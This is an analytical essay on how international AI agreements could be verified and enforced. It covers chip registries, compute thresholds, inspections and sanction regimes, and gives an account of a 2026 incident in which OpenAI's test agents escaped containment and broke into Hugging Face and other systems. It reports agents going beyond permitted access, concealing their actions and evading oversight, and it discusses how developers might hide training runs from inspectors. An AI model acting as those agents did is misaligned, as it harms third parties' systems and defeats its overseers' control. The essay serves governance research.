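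Model weights are numbers in a file. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so an inspector who finds the original still doesn't know whether copies exist elsewhere. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it. As Trager and colleagues observed, many companies and states can therefore use an advanced system once they have obtained it.

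Defenders of the analogy reply that advanced chips are AI's equivalent of uranium. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Ho and colleagues note that a small number of countries dominate the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from factories in Taiwan. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a register of who owns specialised AI chips, with a unique number for each chip. An agency could then count chips, though it could never count copies of a model. The next section examines how well that would work.

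Chips are in one way even easier to control than nuclear material, because they wear out or become outdated within several years, while plutonium remains usable for thousands. If an agency controlled the supply of new chips, old, unregistered stocks would lose their importance.

But a given chip becomes more dangerous over time, because the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. The amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb, by contrast, is much the same as it was in 1945. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. The estimates relied partly on image-recognition systems, so they are only a rough guide to frontier models, but even a much slower fall would eventually put the same ability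 within reach of many more groups. Controls on chips can therefore delay the spread of a capability, but can't prevent it for ever unless governments also restrict research, as MIRI proposes.

Private ownership is a weaker objection to the analogy. Private companies run many nuclear power plants and most chemical factories, and international inspectors visit both. But an inspector could steal something more valuable from an AI company. A few hours with the wrong file could give a rival the result of an entire training programme, whereas touring a reactor would not let anyone copy it. An AI inspectorate would therefore need stricter limits on what its staff could see, which would also limit what they could find out.

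AI is also harder to separate into safe and dangerous parts. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a few sensitive activities, especially enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. Billions of people already use AI, and the same general-purpose model may write a school timetable or help with a cyberattack. The closest equivalent to enrichment is a very large training run, because few organisations can carry one out and it happens before the model reaches the public.

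The nuclear model is therefore most useful for an agency that acts before or during training. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, it offers little help, and the health rules are a better guide. The government that discovered the danger would have to report it quickly, and the agency would convene the other governments to decide which hospitals, banks and laboratories to protect first.

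## How could anyone check that an agreement is being kept?

Suppose governments agree that nobody may train a very large AI model without approval, that approved training must follow safety rules, and that companies may release only models that have passed a test. Inspectors would then have to establish three things:

1. Nobody is carrying out a large training run in secret.
2. Each declared run is what the developer claims, and it follows the rules.
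3. The model that customers use is the one that passed the test.

These checks need different evidence. A satellite image may reveal a data centre, but it can't show what the chips inside are computing. Even a perfect record of one data centre doesn't help inspectors find another. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a cheater will cheat in whichever way is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden data centres, a careful cheater would hide a data centre and face a 40% risk of being caught.

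The paper describes six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could cover all the checks, so one could catch what another missed. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, together they would detect it 87.5% of the time.

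### How many chips does a large run need?

Most proposals rely on counting chips, because data and algorithms take up almost no space and electricity has too many other uses. The size of the limit determines how many chips inspectors are looking for.

Take a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and assume that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice:

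10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could therefore complete the run with about 29,000 chips in 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 290 chips for the same period.

Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals whose strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. They estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW, and that satellites can reliably find only data centres above roughly that size.

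| Limit on a training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power | Large enough for satellites to find reliably? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | No |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.29 MW | No |

A 10 MW data centre is easier to spot from above than a 1 MW one mostly because of its cooling equipment. It fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which stand out on such a small building. The equipment on a 1 MW data centre looks like what many hospitals and supermarkets have on their roofs. In the study behind the 10 MW figure, a classifier working from satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. This is weak evidence for an exact cut-off, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

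Electricity records have a similar weakness. A 2023 estimate is that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An inspectorate that visited 20 a week would need 17 to 66 weeks to visit all those above 10 MW, but 10 to 29 years to visit all those above 0.1 MW. Many other businesses also use 0.29 MW, so inspectors relying on electricity records would have even more sites to check.

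These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried to hide could perhaps conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. A 10²⁶ limit is therefore much easier to monitor than a 10²⁴ limit, but satellites alone can't guarantee that either is being kept.

### Tracking chips from the factory

A chip registry would record the owner and location of each AI chip from the factory to the data centre. Inspectors would visit random samples to check that the chips were at their registered locations. This is feasible because few companies make the essential parts. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Registration also works almost as well under a low limit as under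 a high one, because it covers every chip and doesn't depend on finding large buildings.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those million chips were as fast as the ones in the example, they could handle more than 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time. Nothing suggests that a single owner has them all, but a registry that started today could not rule out a secret run.

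The United States may introduce location tracking for its own reasons. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in 2026, and the Senate's annual defence bill includes a companion version. The act would require tracking mechanisms on exported advanced chips. This would help American officials find smuggled chips in China, but a treaty would also need to give Chinese officials information about chips in the United States, which the act would not do.

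States can also look for hidden chips without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) identifies ten methods and separates those that any state can use alone, which arms-control experts call national technical means, from those that require access to the other state's facilities. For example, a government can buy satellite images on its own, but it has to negotiate before its inspectors can enter a foreign data centre.

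### Checking a declared run

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, compare them with the registry and look for signs of tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable today, although it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a chatbot or forecasting the weather.

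To find that out, inspectors would have to combine the developer's records with independent measurements. One version would work as follows:

1. The developer logs which chips it used, for how long, and with what code and data. It also hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from those files. The code doesn't reveal the contents, but anyone who later altered a file would get a different code.
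2. Inspectors pick random segments of the run and repeat them on computers they trust. The results should closely match the developer's.
3. Sensors measure the power that the chips used. If the declared work explains only 80% of it, the developer has to account for the rest.
4. Inspectors test whether the run obeyed the rules, for example by adding up the operations or searching the data for prohibited biological sequences.

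Random checks are much better at finding large deceptions than small ones. If a developer falsified 5% of the segments and inspectors repeated 60 of them, the inspectors would pick at least one false segment about 95% of the time. If it falsified only 0.1%, the chance would fall to about 6%. Inspectors would also have to recognise the segment as false. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to produce convincing records of work it never did, and that the tests for catching this are incomplete.

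Audits of computing use would also be imprecise. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing and disclose how much goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that error applies to all of a company's computing, a company with a million chips could leave 60,000 unexplained, about twice as many as a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs. Such an audit could show that a company had moved most of its computing from research to serving customers, but it could not rule out a single forbidden training run.

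Inspectors could get a more detailed picture by recording the data that chips exchange, using devices that Baker and colleagues call network taps. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but installing them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre, and there are millions of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a cheaper option, tapping the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. Inspectors could compare that traffic with the declared work at far fewer points, but they would miss what chips inside a cluster send each other, and the method would not help them find undeclared chips.

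The most detailed evidence would come from the chips themselves. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could digitally sign a record of everything the chip computes. Inspectors could use the signed record to confirm that a model came from particular code and data. Some AI chips already have such features, but they are not secure enough to rely on against a hostile government. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but others are permanent and could require replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

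### Is the released model the one that passed?

A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and then sell a different one. Cryptographic commitments can prevent the simplest version of this. The testers would record a code computed from the weights they examined, and chips with the right security features could later certify that an answer came from weights with the same code. Changing even one parameter would change the code.

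The same precision would cause problems in practice, because developers update their models often and every update would break the match. An agreement would have to specify which changes require a new test. Otherwise inspectors would have to retest a model after every trivial correction, or developers could make a large change through many small ones.

A released model can behave differently from the one that was tested even if their weights match, because the company can give it better tools, more computing time per answer or weaker filters. National institutes often test versions with fewer safeguards than the public version has, so an inspector would have to confirm separately that the promised safeguards were in place.

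An inspector without special hardware could use the public product and compare its answers with the test results. This costs almost nothing and might expose a crude substitution. But a dishonest developer might recognise the inspector's questions, and the inspector would learn nothing about models the company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### Would an insider talk?

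Large AI projects need many people, and each of them could reveal a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. These lists leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres.

Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has told inspectors, in confidence, so that they can recognise false statements. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. They could report anonymously and receive rewards. Interviews could also reveal what employees are trying to hide, because a group has to keep its false story consistent.

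The Paris Call leaves open which office would receive whistleblowers' reports. Under a treaty, that office would have to be outside the whistleblower's country, because an employee who discovered that their own government was running a secret project would gain nothing by reporting it to that government.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept messages without the other side's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than discovering them itself. Smaller countries might rely on the United States and China to watch each other, but they would not learn of violations that both preferred to ignore.

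A small, loyal and well-guarded team would defeat all three methods at once, so the methods are not independent in the way the 87.5% calculation assumes. AI could make such teams smaller by doing more of the engineering. Sensors and taps would fail for different reasons, which is the best argument for combining them with human sources.

### What is ready now?

The verification methods that work today mostly involve people and images, while those that could check computations in detail still need development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the source of most of the time estimates.

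| Method | Usable now? | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity records | Yes, for large data centres | Better ways to recognise small ones |
| On-site inspection | Yes | Permission to enter and enough trained inspectors |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Yes, with little preparation | Protection for staff and evidence of how well they work |
| Chip registry | Partly | Cooperation from manufacturers and a search for older chips |
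| Network taps and power sensors | No | Perhaps only several months of focused work, though some analytical problems are unsolved |
| Security features already in chips | Partly | Testing against very capable attackers |
| New security features in chips | No | Several years to design them and replace enough older chips |
| A full system for checking data-centre computing | No | A few years of intense work; Harack and colleagues expect it to be feasible after five |

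The estimate of several months is the most optimistic, and it is plausible for building a working device but not for equipping the world's data centres. Harack and colleagues think taps and sensors could be quick to make because they don't require the most advanced factories. But they also say that the cost and timing of installing network hardware on a large scale are unknown, and Baker and colleagues describe unsolved problems in interpreting the data.

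The estimates also depend on money and political support. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, enough to buy about 137 H100s at the price they use. In August 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described a small group of engineers working on the technology. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in a 1 December post, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that the technical tools are not ready to deploy.

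Governments could still verify a strict agreement without these tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater physical access can often substitute for missing technology. In the extreme case, inspectors could confirm that a data centre has no power. This is reliable, but cutting the power would also shut down every hospital, bank and school service that runs there. Better tools would let governments stop dangerous training while those services kept running, and more governments would probably sign such an agreement.

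### Inspection without theft

A developer can best prove that it followed the rules by showing inspectors everything, but full access is also what would help a rival most. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Inspectors might see military plans as well as model weights, and governments also worry that inspection equipment could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage.

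Their main answer is a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. A check would take place in these steps:

1. The developer's machines produce commitments to the code, data and model in use.
2. The developer sends the actual files, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments.
4. They run the inspectors' tests, which the developer can't see in advance and prepare for.
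5. Only the result leaves the building, perhaps as a simple pass or fail.

Neither side would see the other's secrets, and limiting the result to a few characters would leave little room to hide other information in it. Both parties could examine the design of the equipment beforehand and take random samples apart. Nuclear inspectors already work under similar restrictions, such as being accompanied by representatives of the host country.

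The main weakness is security, because one building would hold the most valuable files of several rival companies and be an exceptional target for thieves. Harack and colleagues list the building's security among the problems that need more research. Delaying the checks by, say, a year would reduce the danger, since older models are worth less to rivals, but inspectors would then discover violations a year late.

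Rules on military AI are even harder to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of serious effort. For ordinary data centres, they advise governments to keep AI chips away from secret military equipment so that inspectors can visit the chips without seeing the equipment. Rivals will sometimes share sensitive information when the alternative seems worse, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons from past security agreements, suggests that states may tolerate more intrusive checks if they believe the danger is greater. Better technology can make inspection less risky, but governments would still have to believe that AI is dangerous enough to justify the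 remaining risk.

### Would the checks keep working?

Developers may not need large data centres if they can train a model across many small ones. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this will work with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that inspectors would have to cover small sites as well. But inspectors can only visit sites they know about. A chip registry would help with the others because it tracks chips wherever they go, and a project spread across many sites might need more staff who could reveal it. Gaming chips are another gap. The best are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, but millions of people own them and would resent having to register them.

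Another objection is that much of a model's ability now comes from work done after the main training run. Developers improve a finished model with further training, and give it tools or more computing time for each answer. The MIRI draft treaty therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for this later training. Just 29 of the chips in the example could reach that limit in 100 days, and no satellite would find them. An agreement could instead require new tests whenever a developer substantially improves a model, and inspectors could check for such changes in registered data centres. This would work for models that remain in those data centres, but not for open-weight models, which anyone can modify elsewhere.

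The most serious objection is that the computing power needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. If it fell tenfold every two years, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take 290 in four years. Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but each reduction would bring more data centres under the rules and make hidden ones harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail well before the monitoring of known ones.

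Baker and colleagues reply that verifiers can still monitor the most advanced models, so that governments learn about new dangers and prepare defences before many others can build similar models. In the four years of the example, software companies could fix the weaknesses that a new model had found, and laboratories could tighten their checks on orders for dangerous DNA. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production, but this would also harm every other user of those chips.

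## What happens when a company or a state does not comply?

Detecting a violation achieves little unless someone can respond to it. The best test so far of who could respond came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without any human telling them to. No treaty obliged OpenAI to report the break-in, but a future agreement on frontier AI would have to cover such events.

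### From the break-in to the reports

The two companies' own accounts, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), establish most of the dates:

- **11 July.** Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got into Hugging Face's systems and extended their access over the weekend.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had already brought in forensic specialists and told law enforcement.
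- **19–20 July.** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it connected its agents to the break-in.
- **21 July.** OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public.
- **26 August.** OpenAI published a technical report after working with the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit AI safety organisations, published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour the same day.

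Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI did. OpenAI could have noticed the problem much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A legal duty to report near misses might not have helped, because a company can't report a problem that its responsible staff have not understood.

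OpenAI says it shared its findings with law enforcement and other government authorities (Business Standard, *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*). The FBI declined to comment for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated the state's consumer protection laws (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Consumer protection law is an indirect basis for investigating a break-in at another company, and its use here suggests that Alabama had no law better suited to the case.

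No public authority appears to have published its own account of the break-in by early December. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small European technology companies, complained in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that self-reporting by the party at fault "is not verification". Hugging Face's records and the METR and Redwood report partly address this complaint, since outsiders can use them to compare OpenAI's account with others. But METR and Redwood have no legal power to demand records, and they could investigate only with OpenAI's cooperation.

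### Who had a right to be told?

The EU's AI Office had the strongest claim, because the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to it "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI notified the European Commission, which confirmed this on 23 July (EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). Officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before telling the public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic's Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

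Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the test was internal and the model unreleased. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the duty covers this case but warn that it may not cover future incidents.

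There are two good arguments for a duty to report. First, one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale when OpenAI disclosed the break-in, although the unreleased model did most of the damage. Second, the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) notes, and agents that have left a test environment are affecting the real world whether or not anyone planned it. A Commission official similarly said that the Act can apply if an escape affects the EU market (Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*). A court may have to decide, because the exemption's drafters were probably thinking of tests that stay inside the laboratory.

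American state laws gave officials even less. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make frontier developers report "critical safety incidents", which they define in four ways. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the definitions require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth applies only if a model:

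- uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring;
- does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour;
- thereby demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

They doubted in July that the case met all three conditions. The first now looks easier to meet, because the Scientific Panel has since described agents that tried to conceal what they were doing. The third is still hard to meet, since a break-in that injured nobody and cost little money falls far short of mass casualties. A developer would also need to know a great deal about an incident to tell whether it had to be reported, even though the purpose of a report is to let the authorities find out what happened.

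| Body | Right to be told about the break-in? | Right to inspect? | Right to impose a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | No | No | No |
| Global Dialogue | No | No | No |
| The Network | No | No | No |
| National institutes outside the EU | Generally no | Only if the developer agrees | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, if the AI Act covers the case | Yes, since 2 August 2026, on the same condition | The Commission can impose one, on the same condition |
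| Agency in the Call for Control | Not specified | Possibly, since it would "enable verification" | Not proposed |

The OECD's public database of AI incidents has an entry on the break-in, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), but it is an AI-generated summary with a warning that it does not represent the organisation's views.

The AI Office has moved slowly but has used its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after it gained the power to enforce them (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible,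 told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own AI agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The sources suggested that the Commission could get around the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If that argument fails, the only regulator in the table that can punish will have no authority over the tests in which the most capable models are first run.

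### Attacks that cross a border

OpenAI did not report every incident. In May its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and outside researchers revealed this in September. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for exploitable security flaws. The law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so a company that reports only the worst ones may still be complying.

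It is unclear whether OpenAI reported a third case to the Commission. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. When asked about this in September, a Commission spokesman said it had received an incident report from OpenAI (ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026)). Euractiv says OpenAI did not report the DseWiki case. The spokesman would not give the date of the report, so he may have meant the earlier one about Hugging Face.

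The case of the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is a harder test because the developer and the victim were in different countries, neither of them in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists access to the portal among the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The Australian government heard about the access only months later. Australia belongs to the Network, but members don't have to pass on news of an attack.

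Ordinary data protection law does not solve this problem, because it relies on the victim to report. In Australia, as in many countries, an organisation that suffers a serious data breach must tell the regulator and the people affected, but it may not know that anyone has been in its systems. The AI developer can find out from its own logs, but few countries require it to report what it finds. By July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Even a report to the EU would not automatically have reached Australia. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries' authorities, but only under a confidentiality agreement.

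Governments faced a similar problem after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. By September, governments had negotiated a convention that requires a state to notify any country that a nuclear accident may affect, and it came into force a month later. An AI version could require a developer to inform its own government within, say, 72 hours of connecting its agents to a foreign computer, and that government to inform the foreign one. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at first and a full report once the company has dealt with the emergency.

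Under such a rule, Australia would have waited days instead of months after OpenAI understood what had happened. A company might respond by not looking closely at its logs, so the rule would also have to require regular searches. Such searches are possible. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found its own three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs.

### How older regimes deal with violators

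The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can report a violator to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do. The IAEA's board first reported North Korea in April 1993, after the country refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The board reported it again a month later. The Council imposed broad sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb and more than 13 years after the first report. North Korea has since carried out five more tests. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

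The Council acted faster over Iran. The board reported the country in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. These sanctions, together with American and European restrictions on oil and banking, helped bring about the 2015 agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month.

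In both countries inspectors found evidence of a problem years before the Council did much about it. But the Iran agreement included a mechanism called snapback. If a participating government complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but could not veto the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China disputed that this was lawful. An AI treaty could likewise fix penalties in advance and have them take effect unless members voted to stop them.

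The Montreal Protocol pressed countries to join by restricting trade with those that had not. From 1990 its members could not import the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members, and they later stopped exporting the chemicals to them. The members also considered restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. This suggests that the proposal by Trager and colleagues to ban goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries may also be impractical.

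The Montreal Protocol is more lenient with members that miss their targets. In 1995 Russia warned that it would not stop making CFCs on time. The other members limited its exports, and donors paid to close its factories. Production ended in 2000. This worked partly because Russia lacked the money to comply and was not trying to gain an advantage by cheating. An AI developer that skips a safety test to beat a competitor has a different motive, and paying it to comply would reward it for breaking the rules.

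FATF can't fine anyone, but three times a year it updates its two lists of countries with weak controls against money laundering. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to improve under supervision. FATF asks its members to apply extra checks or stronger countermeasures to countries on the "black list", which in 2025 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Much of the remaining pressure comes from banks, because dealing with a listed country takes more work and carries more risk. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. South Africa joined the grey list in February 2023 and left it in October 2025, after completing 22 agreed reforms.

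FATF's lists work less well against powerful countries. In its 2016 review, FATF gave the United States the lowest rating for the transparency of company ownership but did not put it on either list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not list it either. A public list of countries with weak AI oversight might influence insurers and corporate customers as FATF's lists influence banks, but the countries that matter most would have the best chance of staying off it.

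### What could governments do to an AI developer?

Four kinds of pressure come up repeatedly in proposals for AI.

| Tool | Who could apply it? | Against whom? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional market access | The EU, or a group of countries acting together | Developers that want customers there | Losing the best models, and possible retaliation |
| Control of chip supply | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | States and companies that need new chips | Lost sales, retaliation and harm to ordinary users |
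| Liability for harm abroad | Courts, or governments under a treaty | Developers, or the states they operate from | Long disputes, and damages that the victim may never collect |
| Suspension of a model | A regulator, the developer's government or the developer | One model or service | Customers lose a tool they depend on |

Emmanuel Macron argued in a message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Companies could easily accept those principles, because many of the principles are too vague to break. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose firmer conditions that include independent audits, and a regulator can check whether a company has had one. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa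 and the EU's members to require pre-release testing and these audits in return for access to their combined markets (PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026)).

Together these countries have more than two billion people and several of the world's largest economies, so few developers would want to lose them all. The plan is most likely to fail because some countries defect. If India insisted on an audit and Japan did not, Japanese companies would get the new model first, and Indian companies would press their government to drop the requirement. The United States might also retaliate. Bloomberg notes that Donald Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, and the harm from a tariff on cars could outweigh what a government gained from a safer model.

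Conditions on market access would help with incidents like the one in July only if they applied to the whole company, because a rule about products would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased model. A government could, for example, refuse to admit any product from a developer that had not submitted its internal testing to an audit.

Restricting chip supply gives more leverage over states, because few countries can replace an advanced chip factory. It works slowly, since a developer that loses access to new chips can keep using the ones it has. It also works best when the countries in the supply chain agree. Taiwan could hardly refuse chips to American companies while it depends on American military support, so this tool is much more likely to serve American policy than an international agency. The target can also retaliate, as China did in October 2025 when it responded to wider American export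 controls by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, magnets and electronics.

Liability would make developers pay for damage without requiring anyone to approve their models first. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, supports this, and Bot Mutiny mentions a lawsuit connected with Hugging Face. Criminal law is less promising. Matthias Spielkamp has suggested using the laws against hacking, but these usually require a person to have intended the unauthorised access. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A civil court could find a company negligent without such intent.

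A treaty could spare victims the need to prove negligence. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault and a private company owned it. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite crashed in northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million three years later. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the American government would owe Australia compensation for damage to Medicare. That would give it a financial reason to supervise OpenAI, but also a reason to refuse to join the treaty. Compensation is least useful against the worst risks, because no company could pay for a pandemic and a claim would come too late.

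Suspension is the fastest tool. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models in June 2026, the company disabled both for everyone for almost three weeks. Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, which sells data backup software, expects a European order to stop using a system to hurt more than a fine (Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026)). He is probably right about large developers, which can pay a fine from revenue but can't easily replace customers who have moved to a competitor. But a hospital or bank that relied on the model would also suffer, so regulators may hesitate to order a suspension. Suspension also doesn't work against copies of an open-weight model, and withdrawing a product from the European market doesn't stop an internal test in California. OpenAI itself quarantined the model behind the July break-in and delayed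 its training runs. Outside the company, only American authorities were well placed to insist on these steps.

### Does an agency need sanctions?

One view is that an institution without sanctions is useless. Florian Martin-Bariteau criticized the Paris Call on these grounds, arguing that promises fail when no regulator follows up on them. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally that states may keep most of their agreements simply because those agreements require little that they wouldn't have done anyway. Once an agreement requires a real sacrifice, members have more to gain from cheating, and only a credible punishment will stop them. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, because a developer that delays a release may lose customers worth billions of dollars.

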